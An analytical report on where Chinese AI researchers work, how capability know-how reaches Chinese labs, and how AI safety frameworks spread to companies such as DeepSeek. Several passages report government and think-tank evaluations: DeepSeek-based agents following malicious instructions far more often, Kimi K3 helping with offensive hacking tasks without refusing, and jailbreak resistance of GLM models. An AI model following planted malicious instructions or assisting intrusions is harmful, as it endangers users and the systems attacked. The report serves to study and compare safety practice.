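Outsiders can seldom inspect an AI laboratory, but they can trace many of its researchers, who name their employers on their papers and often post their career histories online. Several think tanks have used these records to work out how many Chinese researchers stayed in the United States, returned to China or never left. The results seem to conflict. In one study, 87 of 100 Chinese researchers in the United States were still there six years later. In another, which looked at researchers behind the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, 70% of those who had moved between countries had ended up in China.

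### Who works where

The largest count is the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published in September 2026. The 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors, and Ma and Yang traced the careers of about 40% of them. They found 41% working in China and 34% in the United States. In 2022 the United States had led by 46% to 27%.

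The data came from OpenReview, the website that handles submissions to NeurIPS. Stan (2026) explains in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that researchers enter their own job histories there, and that Ma and Yang processed the entries with AI tools and had people check the results. The 2022 figures came from a much smaller random sample, so chance may account for part of the change, though probably not for all of a 14-point rise. The Economist drew its own sample of 600 papers from the same conference, with almost 4,000 authors, and also put China ahead, by 37% to 32%.

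Conference papers are an imperfect guide to who builds the strongest models. Chinese scientists often need them to get promoted, as The Economist points out, while many of America's best researchers now work at companies that publish little. If a researcher at an American company stops publishing, the American share of papers falls even though she hasn't moved.

Ma and Yang treat the country of a person's first degree as her origin. By that definition, 57% of the researchers in 2025 were of Chinese origin, up from 46% in 2022. Of these, 69% worked in China, up from 57%. Multiplying the two figures gives the share of all the researchers who both started in China and worked there:

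2022: 0.46 × 0.57 ≈ 26%

2025: 0.57 × 0.69 ≈ 39%.

If the proportion working in China had stayed at 57%, the 2025 figure would have been about 32%. So roughly half of the 13-point rise came from more of the world's leading researchers starting out in China, and the other half came from a higher proportion working at home, whether they had stayed or returned. Very few foreigners contributed. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives China's total share as 40.6%, only slightly more than the 39% who had started there.

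Over the same three years, Chinese-origin researchers working outside China fell only slightly as a share of the total, from about 20% to about 18%. Their number probably rose, because the conference grew a great deal. Among researchers in the United States, the share with a Chinese first degree rose by 4 percentage points. China became the largest employer of these researchers, but many still worked in American laboratories.

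In the study, there were 30 researchers of Chinese origin in the United States for every researcher of American origin in China, down from 46 in 2022. This ratio leaves out Chinese researchers who took their doctorates in the United States and then went home, so it doesn't show how many return. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), a reprint from the *New York Times*, describes the American-origin researcher in China as having "made the opposite journey", which a reader could take to mean that one Chinese researcher goes home for every 30 who stay in America.

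### Following people and following a company

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, started with a sample of 675 authors from the 2019 NeurIPS conference and followed the 100 who had taken their first degree in China and were working or studying at American institutions. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese ones and 3 were elsewhere. Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors.

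With only 100 people in the group, the underlying rate of return could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 18%. Six years may also be too short to see who returns. Tech Buzz China's *China AI Atlas*, which draws on the OpenReview histories of 10,969 researchers with Chinese affiliations, suggests that those who return tend to do so seven to ten years after their doctorates. Most researchers in that dataset finished their doctorates recently, so many of those abroad have yet to decide whether to return.

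The DeepSeek figures come from Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traced the researchers named on the company's first five papers through OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research. Their June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution covered seven papers and 356 authors. They found affiliations for 271 authors, of whom 145 (53.5%) had never had one outside China. Of those who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China. Eighty had been affiliated with an American institution at some point, and most of them were now in China.

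Of the 49 authors in the 2025 study with American affiliations, 31 had spent only one year in the United States. Nine had stayed for five years or more, but only three of them still had an American post. In the larger 2026 group, length of stay also did not predict whether a researcher returned.

The OpenAlex catalogue may have exaggerated how international these careers were. The American institutions in the 2025 study include Boston Children's Hospital, the drug company Pfizer and a fuel cell maker. A few AI engineers may have worked at such places, but it seems more likely that OpenAlex sometimes merged people who share a name. The study also lists repeated moves between China and the United States for Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, although press profiles describe an education and career in China. The true share who never left China could therefore be higher than 53.5%. The 85 authors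 with no known affiliation might raise it further, since people missing from the catalogue tend to be junior.

### How all three counts can be true

The three studies selected people in different ways.

| Who was counted | How people got into the group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 NeurIPS authors | Published at the 2025 conference, wherever they worked | 69% of those of Chinese origin worked in China |
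| 100 researchers of Chinese origin | Were at American institutions in 2019 | 10 had gone to Chinese institutions by 2025 |
| 356 DeepSeek authors | Contributed to a Chinese company's papers | 70.3% of those who had moved between countries ended up in China |

A Chinese researcher who earned her doctorate in America and stayed to work at Google could appear in the first two groups but would hardly ever appear in the third, because she wouldn't be working on DeepSeek's models. Similarly, someone who looked only at the 10 of Sheehan and Zhuang's 100 people whom Chinese institutions had hired would find that all 10 had gone to China, even though 87 of the 100 had stayed in America. The DeepSeek figures show where one company found its staff, so they can't be used to estimate what proportion of American-trained researchers leave.

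The Economist reports a higher rate of return than Sheehan and Zhuang. Among Chinese authors with foreign graduate degrees, 28% were back in China by 2025, up from 12% in 2019. This group includes people who studied in Europe, Singapore or elsewhere, and people who returned many years ago. Returnees may also be overrepresented among conference authors, because a professor in Beijing keeps publishing after a classmate at a secretive American company has stopped.

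Chinese scientists in general do seem to be returning home more often. More than 90% of Chinese citizens who earned American doctorates in science and engineering in the early 2000s were still in the United States five years later. For more recent graduates the figure is about 83%, according to Stanford SCCEI's *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*. The share who leave has therefore risen from less than 10% to about 17%, although most still stay.

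### Why the counts can't isolate visa rules

Ma and Yang cite tighter American visa rules and the growth of China's AI industry as the two likely reasons why more Chinese researchers work in China. Their data can't separate the effects of the two, because both changed over the same years and the study has no comparison group that faced only one of them.

The timing only weakly supports the visa explanation. The Economist found that about a third of authors with Chinese first degrees worked in China in 2019, 58% in 2022 and 68% in 2025. Most of the rise came in the first three years, when the US issued Proclamation 10043, its ban on graduate students and researchers with certain Chinese ties. But the pandemic began in the same period, and both the US and China closed their borders to most travellers. Sheehan and Zhuang note that even in late 2025, there were fewer than 30% as many daily flights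 between the two countries as before the pandemic.

Ma and Yang also report that the share of Indian talent working in the United States fell between 2022 and 2025. The proclamation doesn't apply to Indians, so something else must have caused that fall.

The proclamation depends on which institution a student attended, so a better test could compare two groups of Chinese universities with similarly strong AI departments. The State Department would usually refuse graduates of the first group and usually admit graduates of the second. If the proportion of graduates who go to America fell much further in the first group after 2020, the rule would be the likely cause. OpenReview already has the career histories economists would need for this comparison, but the State Department doesn't publish a full list of the institutions it treats as barred.

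Such a test would still miss people who stayed away because the United States seemed hostile, since hostility affects graduates in both groups. Flynn and colleagues found that students and scientists had begun turning away from the country before the main restrictions existed.

### Returnees, third countries and motives

Yang Zhilin is the best-known returnee in Chinese AI. He graduated from Tsinghua University in 2015 and earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where he was the lead author of widely cited papers on language models. According to *彭博社：中国人才不再迷恋美国，AI天才们正成群结队回家* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网's summary of a Bloomberg article, he also worked at Facebook's AI laboratory and at Google Brain. In 2023 he founded Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models, in China. Investors valued the company at $35 billion in the summer of 2026.

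According to the same article, Yang's doctoral supervisor told an Apple executive that Yang was going back to China, and the executive suggested that Yang work in Apple's Beijing office. If Yang had accepted, he would have taken his skills to Beijing but worked under an American company's rules for testing and release.

Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that Yao Shunyu moved more recently from OpenAI to Tencent, where he became chief AI scientist. His case is closer than Yang's to that of the imagined researcher who leaves a Californian company for one in Hangzhou, because he went straight from a leading American laboratory to a Chinese rival.

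Some important researchers moved the other way. Kaiming He helped develop the residual network, or ResNet, at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing. ResNet is a design that makes very deep neural networks trainable, and most generative AI models now use its central idea. He is now a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and also works for Google DeepMind, according to 凤凰网's *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026), which summarises an article by Damien Ma. An American company funded the ResNet research in Beijing, and the design spread elsewhere through a published paper.

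Third countries get little attention in these counts, and only 3 of Sheehan and Zhuang's 100 researchers had gone to one. But in Ma and Yang's ranking of institutions, Singapore's two main universities rose from 25th and 29th in 2022 to 13th and 16th in 2025, and South Korea's KAIST climbed twelve places to third. Those gains may not have come from Chinese researchers who couldn't get into America, since South Korea keeps 77% of its own talent. It can also be hard to assign someone to a country. Guo Yichen, an entrepreneur who studied at Berkeley and Harvard, moved to Singapore and founded a company there, but he spends half his time in Beijing.

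The reasons researchers give for moving also make it hard to attribute their moves to visa rules alone. Early-career researchers who had recently moved back to China, or had gone back and forth, told The Economist about a strong job market, interesting work and being near their families. Some still thought America was the better place for research. One researcher, who had been at MIT while his wife lived elsewhere, joined the Chinese laboratory Zhipu and said on a podcast that he had returned for her. Ma describes pay at Chinese AI companies as "pretty comparable" to Silicon Valley's, according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026). Chinese governments also offer money, including up to a million yuan (about $150,000) for qualifying entrepreneurs in Shenzhen.

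A Chinese student at Princeton who was considering a job at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, told Nikkei Asia that it was possible to work at the frontier in China too. American companies such as Microsoft also have laboratories in Beijing, but the student had heard a rumour that staff there couldn't use the same cloud services as in America, and said that if that was true, it made more sense to go directly to a Chinese company. If many graduates reason this way, limits on what American firms' Beijing offices can use will send people to the firms' competitors.

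Restrictions may also affect junior researchers more than famous ones. In *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), Li, a researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, describes a growing division between founders and elite scientists, who can still find ways to cross borders, and students and mid-career engineers, who may find it harder. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," Li said. That is plausible, since mid-career engineers often keep long training runs going. But it is a forecast, and none of the counts tracks these engineers unless they write papers.

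### How know-how travels without people

A Chinese laboratory can learn to train better models in at least five ways that don't require anyone to change jobs.

Papers are the oldest of these ways of spreading know-how. DeepSeek's papers explain how it reduced the memory its models need, divided work among specialised parts of a network, and trained a model to reason. The strongest American companies publish less than they used to. If they keep their best methods private, rivals have more to gain from hiring employees who know those methods.

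Open-weight models are AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download. A laboratory can run such a model, study it and train it further on its own data. As with the Soviet furnace at Tangshan, the laboratory gets something that works without the instruction needed to build the next one. The parameters don't show how the developers chose their data or which training runs failed. Chinese and American companies build on each other's open-weight models. DeepSeek built some of its smaller models on Meta's Llama, and Sheehan and Zhuang report that many American start-ups now build on Kimi and on Alibaba's Qwen because these models perform well for the price.

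A laboratory can also copy from a model's outputs, a method called distillation. Its engineers ask a strong model a very large number of questions, collect the answers and train a weaker model to produce similar ones. DeepSeek openly used outputs from its own R1 model to improve six smaller models based on Qwen and Llama. Distilling a competitor's model usually breaks its terms of use. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this to OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers. Both accusers compete with these companies, and neither accusation establishes how much the copying improved the Chinese models. Visa rules don't prevent distillation, because the questions and answers travel over the internet.

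Theft can provide technical details that papers leave out. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers. He had copied confidential files while working with Chinese companies. Successful thefts tend to stay hidden, so the known cases give no reliable idea of the total. Sheehan told Nikkei Asia that it was hard to imagine anything stolen matching what Chinese researchers contribute to American AI, which he put at a quarter to a third of the country's research. He was comparing America's overall gains and losses, and a single stolen design could still save a Chinese laboratory months of work.

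Finally, a laboratory can work out a technique for itself, often after learning that it is possible. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining in detail how it had trained the model. Four months later DeepSeek published R1, which matched a later version of o1 on reasoning tasks, and described its method. DeepSeek's engineers had rewarded the model for correct answers over very many attempts and let it develop its own ways of reasoning. They had known since September that long reasoning improved results, just as Soviet physicists knew after Hiroshima that an atomic bomb would work. If OpenAI's accusation is right, R1 also benefited from copied answers, so DeepSeek may have reached its result only partly on its own.

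DeepSeek's engineers had evidently acquired tacit skill too. Training V3, the model beneath R1, took 2.788 million hours of computing on specialised chips. They reported that the error rate never jumped beyond recovery and that they never had to go back to an earlier saved copy. The Economist found that none of R1's core contributors had a foreign degree, but Zegart and Johnston list foreign affiliations for several of them, including Carnegie Mellon and the University of Michigan. Some of these may be name-matching errors. Others may be visits, which don't lead to a degree but can still teach a good deal. Collins's laser builders learned mostly from visits and telephone calls.

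### The gap between Chinese and American models

Machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka measured the combined result of all these routes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). He used test scores from the company Artificial Analysis to compare open-weight models with the best closed models, which their developers keep on their own servers. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

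The estimated lag is longer in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for open-weight models. The lag may be longer because cyber skills are harder to copy, or because developers tune their models to the tests used in general rankings. Both comparisons leave out models that American laboratories have built but not released, so the gap between what the two countries' engineers can build is probably wider than either figure.

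The lag in know-how could also be shorter than the lag between models, because American companies have much better access to advanced chips. A Chinese laboratory that knew everything its American rival knew might still be months behind because it couldn't run as many experiments.

Even so, three months is very little time. An engineer who resigned from an American company on the day it released a model would barely have settled into her new job in Beijing before her employer was supposed to match it. She might have had a head start from knowing the method for some months before the release. But Chinese laboratories have kept up through one American release after another, and repeated well-timed resignations seem unlikely to explain this. The laboratories probably learn about most new methods from papers, other people's models and their own experiments.

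### How much movers can explain

The Economist's figures allow a rough estimate of how many of China's leading researchers are returnees. About three-fifths of the authors with Chinese first degrees continued their studies in China, so at most 40% took graduate degrees abroad, and 28% of those came back:

0.40 × 0.28 ≈ 0.11.

So about 11% of all these authors had returned with foreign graduate degrees. Since 68% of the authors now work in China, these returnees make up at most about one in six of the authors there. This figure leaves out people who went abroad only for a visit or a job. The DeepSeek count includes them, and 30% of its authors with known affiliations had some American experience. On either measure, most of the people who build and study AI models in China trained there.

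The number of researchers who move may be a poor measure of their effect. One person who has trained a very large model may help a new laboratory more than a hundred graduates who haven't, and there is good evidence that a few people can have large effects. The émigré chemists whom Moser and colleagues studied, for example, drew many new inventors into their fields. The 10 people who returned to China in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample were also unusually influential. Two founded companies, two became leaders at large technology firms and five became professors at some of the country's top universities. The professors may matter most in the long run because of the students they train.

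DeepSeek's figures give the reply some further support. Thirty-one people contributed to all seven papers, and only 10 of them had spent their entire recorded careers in China, a smaller share than among all the authors. The researchers with American experience were also the most cited in the company. But talented people are more likely to get a place abroad, so they might have been just as productive had they stayed in China. The career histories also come from the same catalogue that seems to have wrongly placed Liang Wenfeng in America.

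The effect of one exceptional returnee depends on who would have taken his place. Yang, whose company Moonshot makes Kimi, the leading open-weight model, learned much of his trade in Pittsburgh. If he had stayed in America, DeepSeek or Alibaba would presumably have had the best Chinese model instead. China's lag would have grown by the gap between Moonshot and the next-best Chinese laboratory, which is unlikely to be large because several strong laboratories are competing. The gap would have been larger ten years ago, when China had few people who could lead such work. Early returnees may have done much to create the competition that now makes each later one less important. Qian Xuesen played a similar part in China's missile programme.

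Researchers who moved therefore seem to have done more to build up China's ability to absorb new methods than to deliver each new method. The evidence on the present gap of a few months fits the hypothesis that capability know-how doesn't depend much on who moves. The evidence is weaker on how China reached that point, because the counts begin in 2019 and most of the returnees who taught the current generation came home before then.

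Restrictions can explain an even smaller share. Yang turned down an American company's offer to keep him, and no published account of his return suggests that a visa rule forced him out. Others did leave or stay away because of the rules, but no one has counted them separately from people who went home for a better job or to live with their wives. The main change since 2019 is that more Chinese researchers work in China without having trained abroad. China's laboratories caught up even though fewer of their new recruits had worked in America, which suggests that domestic training and research grew fast enough to make up for the lost contact.

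## How far AI safety practice has spread, and who carried it

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published its first policy for deciding which of its models are too dangerous to release. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, had published one in September 2023, so the practice took 39 months to reach DeepSeek. The best Chinese models trail the best public American ones by only a few months. This looks like good evidence that safety practice spreads more slowly than capability know-how, but restrictions on researchers' movement may not be the reason. Mistral, Europe's leading AI company, still had no such policy in June 2026, even though there is no visa ban between France and the United States.

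### Safety techniques in published papers

Chinese researchers have quickly taken up published safety techniques. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety*, a count of English-language papers from 2019 to 2024, lists 11,829 with an author at an American organisation, 6,772 with one at a Chinese organisation and 2,588 with one in Germany. Over that period, output grew by 365% in China and 66% in the United States.

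American papers still have more influence. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that 44% of the most-cited tenth of safety papers had American authors and 18% had Chinese ones. Americans wrote 2.4 times as many of these highly cited papers as Chinese researchers, compared with about 1.7 times as many safety papers overall. Chinese researchers also write a smaller share of the world's safety papers than of its AI papers, though the count leaves out work with no English title or abstract.

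The American papers make up 21% of the total, which implies more than 56,000 papers worldwide, far too many for all of them to be about models that deceive their developers or help people build weapons. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that promotes and tracks AI safety in China, keeps a narrower count of Chinese papers on "frontier" safety, meaning the severe risks of the most capable models. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) gives an average of nearly 15 such papers a month in the six months before its publication in May 2024. According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), the count was about 36 in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026. Single months may not be typical, but output seems to have almost quadrupled in two years. Proclamation 10043, which was in force throughout, evidently didn't stop Chinese researchers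 from taking up the subject, although they might have done so faster without it.

Most of the Chinese groups work at universities, where they can publish a method but can't delay a company's launch. A large exception is the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that also builds models. In 2025 its researchers tested about 20 Chinese and Western models for dangerous abilities and wrote a report of roughly 100 pages. According to the newsletter Import AI, they looked for much the same dangers as Western researchers and found similar results.

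### What companies test, and what outsiders find

Companies publish much less about the safety of their own products. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to only 31 of the models, and only nine had results by launch day.

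The percentage is hard to interpret. A company that releases ten sizes of one model may test only the largest, and SemiAnalysis acknowledged that companies could have run tests in private. It also counted only Chinese companies, so there is no American figure for comparison. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank, invites companies to register their models for safety tests but withholds the names from most of the results, according to the newsletter ChinAI. A Chinese company may therefore know how its model performed even though nobody abroad can find out.

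Outsiders can also test models directly instead of relying on what companies choose to publish. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, has examined several Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models lag behind American ones in security as well as performance. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, states that agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions.

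Researchers from Tsinghua University founded the Beijing company Z.ai in 2019. CAISI found that its GLM-5.2 model resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to trick a model into answering forbidden requests, better than other open-weight Chinese models. It also found that GLM-5.2 had weaker safeguards on biology than American models.

CAISI and the British government's AI Security Institute then jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model helped with offensive hacking tasks without refusing. It wasn't very good at them. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that it failed to take control in any of 41 tasks involving the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. The strongest comparison models succeeded in 20 on average.

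Readers in Beijing have reason to distrust these American tests, since CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also enforces the chip controls against China. But the British took part in the Kimi test, and Chinese testers have found similar problems. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes tests by a state-affiliated think tank, which found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for hacking.

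A better objection is that the comparisons confuse nationality with openness. An American company can put filters around a closed model on its own servers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out such filters and train away the model's refusals, so its developer gains less by adding these safeguards. A fairer comparison would be between Kimi's safeguards and those of an American open-weight model such as Amazon's Ergo. In the Kimi K3 test, the two institutes had switched off the closed American models' outer safeguards, so the scores compare hacking skill and don't show whose safeguards were better.

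### The AI Safety Index

The broadest comparison of companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June 2026. It sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas. The indicators include whether a company tests for dangerous abilities, whether outsiders check those tests and whether staff can safely report problems. Seven independent experts graded the companies, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale where A is 4.0, C is 2.0 and F is 0.

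| Company | Main base | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | C+ | B− | B− |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Britain and United States | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D+ | C− | D− |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | F | D− | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | D− | C− |
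| xAI | United States | 0.65 | D− | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | F |

In the Summer index, the six companies outside China average 1.54 and the three Chinese companies average 0.74. But scores outside China range from 0.33 to 2.66, a spread almost three times the gap between the two averages. xAI scored below two of the Chinese companies, even though it is in California and can hire from OpenAI and Anthropic without sponsoring anyone's visa. The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), likewise found the clearest divide between the top three companies and the rest. The Summer index includes no Korean or Gulf companies.

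The grades suggest that the index partly rewards paperwork. On risk assessment, which depends on what a company documents, OpenAI beats Z.ai by 2.3 points. On current harms, which depends largely on how models behave in standard tests, OpenAI leads by only 0.3, partly because the reviewers also marked it down over lawsuits about users' suicides. Even so, two of the three Chinese companies look much closer to the leaders in tests of their products than in reviews of their documents.

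Some indicators also favour Western forms of cooperation. Five of the ten indicators on information sharing cover voluntary acts such as signing the European Union's code of practice, answering the institute's own survey or reporting to the G7, which China doesn't belong to. The institute tried to compensate by briefing its seven reviewers on Chinese regulation, and one of them, Yi Zeng, runs an AI safety organisation in Beijing. The institute admits that it can't always tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that its method may undervalue safety culture.

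### Risk frameworks, from publication to use

A risk framework is a company's written statement of which dangerous abilities it will test for, what results would trigger stronger protection, and who decides. Companies date these documents, and the dates give the best available estimate of the lag in the spread of safety practice.

| Organisation | First published framework | Months after Anthropic |
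|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | – |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8 |
| Naver (South Korea) | June 2024 | 9 |
| Meta, xAI (draft) and G42 (Abu Dhabi) | February 2025 | 17 |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, with Concordia AI | July 2025 | 22 |
| DeepSeek | December 2026 | 39 |

Three of the organisations published in February 2025 to meet a deadline agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris. The signatories included Naver, G42, Mistral and Z.ai, then called Zhipu. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* judged in 2025 that compliance was patchy everywhere and that none of the Chinese signatories had kept the promise. In June 2026, the Future of Life Institute still found no framework at Z.ai, Alibaba or Mistral.

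Seventeen Chinese companies signed China's own version of the Seoul promises in December 2024, according to the China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). A second round followed at a Shanghai conference in July 2025, and AI Frontiers noted that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute called the commitments signed by companies without frameworks "generic and used only as a reference". The Shanghai AI Laboratory's document is more substantial because the laboratory published test results with it, but the laboratory's models aren't among the most widely used.

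DeepSeek has published a risk management policy that covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. It places each new model in one of three tiers for each danger (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). A model in the lowest tier, L1, is less capable in that area than the best open-weight model, and DeepSeek may release it after the usual safety checks. L2 covers models that match or beat the best open-weight model, and L3 covers those that match the best closed ones. A committee of at least seven people from management, security, legal, product and other teams must approve the release of any weights in L2 or L3. Testers first switch off the filters on DeepSeek's own service, because people who download the weights don't get those filters.

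The tiers are weak because they depend on what other companies have released. If Moonshot published an open-weight model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, a DeepSeek model that did this slightly less well would count as L1 and avoid the committee. It would still have to pass the usual checks. American frameworks have a related flaw. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute complained that companies had left themselves room to relax their rules if competitors did not adopt similar ones.

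On paper, DeepSeek has given a named committee authority over some releases, which is more than some leading companies have done. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a launch independently of top executives, and noted that OpenAI's leaders can override their safety advisers. Nobody yet knows whether DeepSeek's committee will ever refuse a release, and 刘 doubts that companies will enforce their own rules when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

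The use of safety practices is harder to date than their publication, but companies do sometimes delay their work for safety. 刘 reports that Anthropic postponed training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its protections, and that OpenAI said it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards. Both statements come from the companies themselves. The closest Chinese example is milder. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held the weights back at first, according to NIST, the agency that houses CAISI. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, described this as a staged release. Such a release puts a company at a disadvantage if its customers want the weights at once. The newsletter also reported in October that Moonshot had begun to curb Kimi's help with hacking.

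Safety practice can also decline where it started, for reasons other than mobility restrictions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold.

### Who carried the practice to China

The people who lead Chinese safety work often trained abroad. The six prominent people listed below come from four organisations. They are not a representative sample, and people with foreign ties are more likely to become known outside China.

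| Person | Role in China | Training or work elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Yang Yaodong | Leads alignment research at Peking University | Doctorate at University College London |
| Andrew Yao | Computer scientist at Tsinghua who warns of extreme risks | Doctorates at Harvard and Illinois; professor at Princeton until 2004 |
| Xue Lan | Works on AI governance at Tsinghua | Doctorate at Carnegie Mellon |
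| Huang Minlie | Builds safety tests for language models at Tsinghua | Took his doctorate at Tsinghua |
| Zhou Bowen | Leads the Shanghai AI Laboratory | Doctorate at the University of Colorado; many years at IBM in the United States |
| Brian Tse | Founded Concordia AI | Policy affiliate of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI |

Five of the six have substantial foreign experience, but most of them came home too early to have brought safety practice with them, because it hardly existed yet. Yao left Princeton in 2004. Zhou worked on language technology at IBM, and left before any company had a framework for testing dangerous abilities. Yang's doctorate was on how several learning programs interact. More probably they came back with technical skill, good English and colleagues abroad, and turned to safety when the subject grew.

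They also had standing. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that concern about extreme risks grew first among China's elite scientists and only later among senior officials. Zhou now chairs a national working group on AI safety standards, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. In that respect he resembles the nuclear specialists who returned to China, although they had gone abroad specifically to learn safety.

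Tse spread safety practice in a different way. After working with a centre devoted to AI safety, he built an organisation, Concordia AI, to pass that practice on. Concordia AI helped write the Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework and tests models on its own monitoring platform, and one of its staff, Kwan Yee Ng, contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026 (2026)*. A few people in an organisation like this can reach many laboratories without working at any of them.

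The framework may have reached DeepSeek in that way. *DeepSeek的AI安全红线政策，符合国内的监管要求吗？* (数码风物志, 2026) says that DeepSeek consulted the second version of the Shanghai framework when it wrote its policy. The article is AI-generated, so it is weak evidence. If it is right, the practice travelled from California to Hangzhou mainly as a document that others in China had already adapted.

European law may have helped too. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, singles out almost the same four dangers as DeepSeek's policy and calls them "systemic risks", a phrase also in the policy's title. DeepSeek has users in Europe, so it may have been writing partly for European regulators, much as Chinese airlines accepted foreign inspection to keep their landing rights. The resemblance doesn't prove this, because the Shanghai framework covers similar dangers.

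### Moves that faced no such barrier

Knowing how safety practice spreads when researchers can move freely helps in judging how much a restriction matters. In 2021 a group of senior OpenAI staff left to found Anthropic in the same city. Several had helped build GPT-3, and Dario Amodei had led OpenAI's research. They took both technical know-how and knowledge of safety practice with them. By its own account, Anthropic had a working version of Claude in 2022 but held it back for fear of speeding up a race. It launched Claude in March 2023 and published its safety framework six months later.

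Few researchers who changed companies have been as well placed as this group to bring safety practice with them. The group left OpenAI partly over disagreements about safety, so its members were more cautious than OpenAI's typical staff. They also owned the new company, so nobody above them could stop them from delaying a launch. The hypothetical researcher who joins a company in Hangzhou has neither advantage.

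OpenAI published its own safety framework three months after Anthropic did, and no researcher had to return from Anthropic to bring the practice with them. Competition between the two companies may have been enough. The British government had also pressed leading companies to publish their safety policies before a summit that November.

The British government started with almost no ability to evaluate advanced models and acquired it in about a year and a half. In 2023 it set up what became the AI Security Institute and recruited people who already knew how to test models. Geoffrey Irving had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung came from OpenAI. David Krueger, an academic who now teaches in Montreal, was a founding research director. In May 2024 the institute published its testing software for anyone to use. That November, it and its American counterpart reported on an Anthropic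 model they had tested before release.

This is quick, and the government wanted what the newcomers knew, as at Istanbul University. The recruits brought their skill in evaluation, but the institute depends on companies for early access and can't stop or delay the release of a model. China launched what it calls its counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025, 15 months after Britain's institute took its first permanent form, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

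Free movement has also produced much less careful companies. Former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers founded Mistral, and xAI's founding team came largely from Google, DeepMind and OpenAI. Both companies quickly built competitive models but received failing grades in the Summer 2026 index. They started in 2023, before any of those laboratories had published a framework, so their founders had less to copy. But Mistral signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 and still had not published a framework two years later. Three groups of founders left leading laboratories without restriction, and only the group that left partly over safety built a company near the top of the index.

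### Why the gap exists

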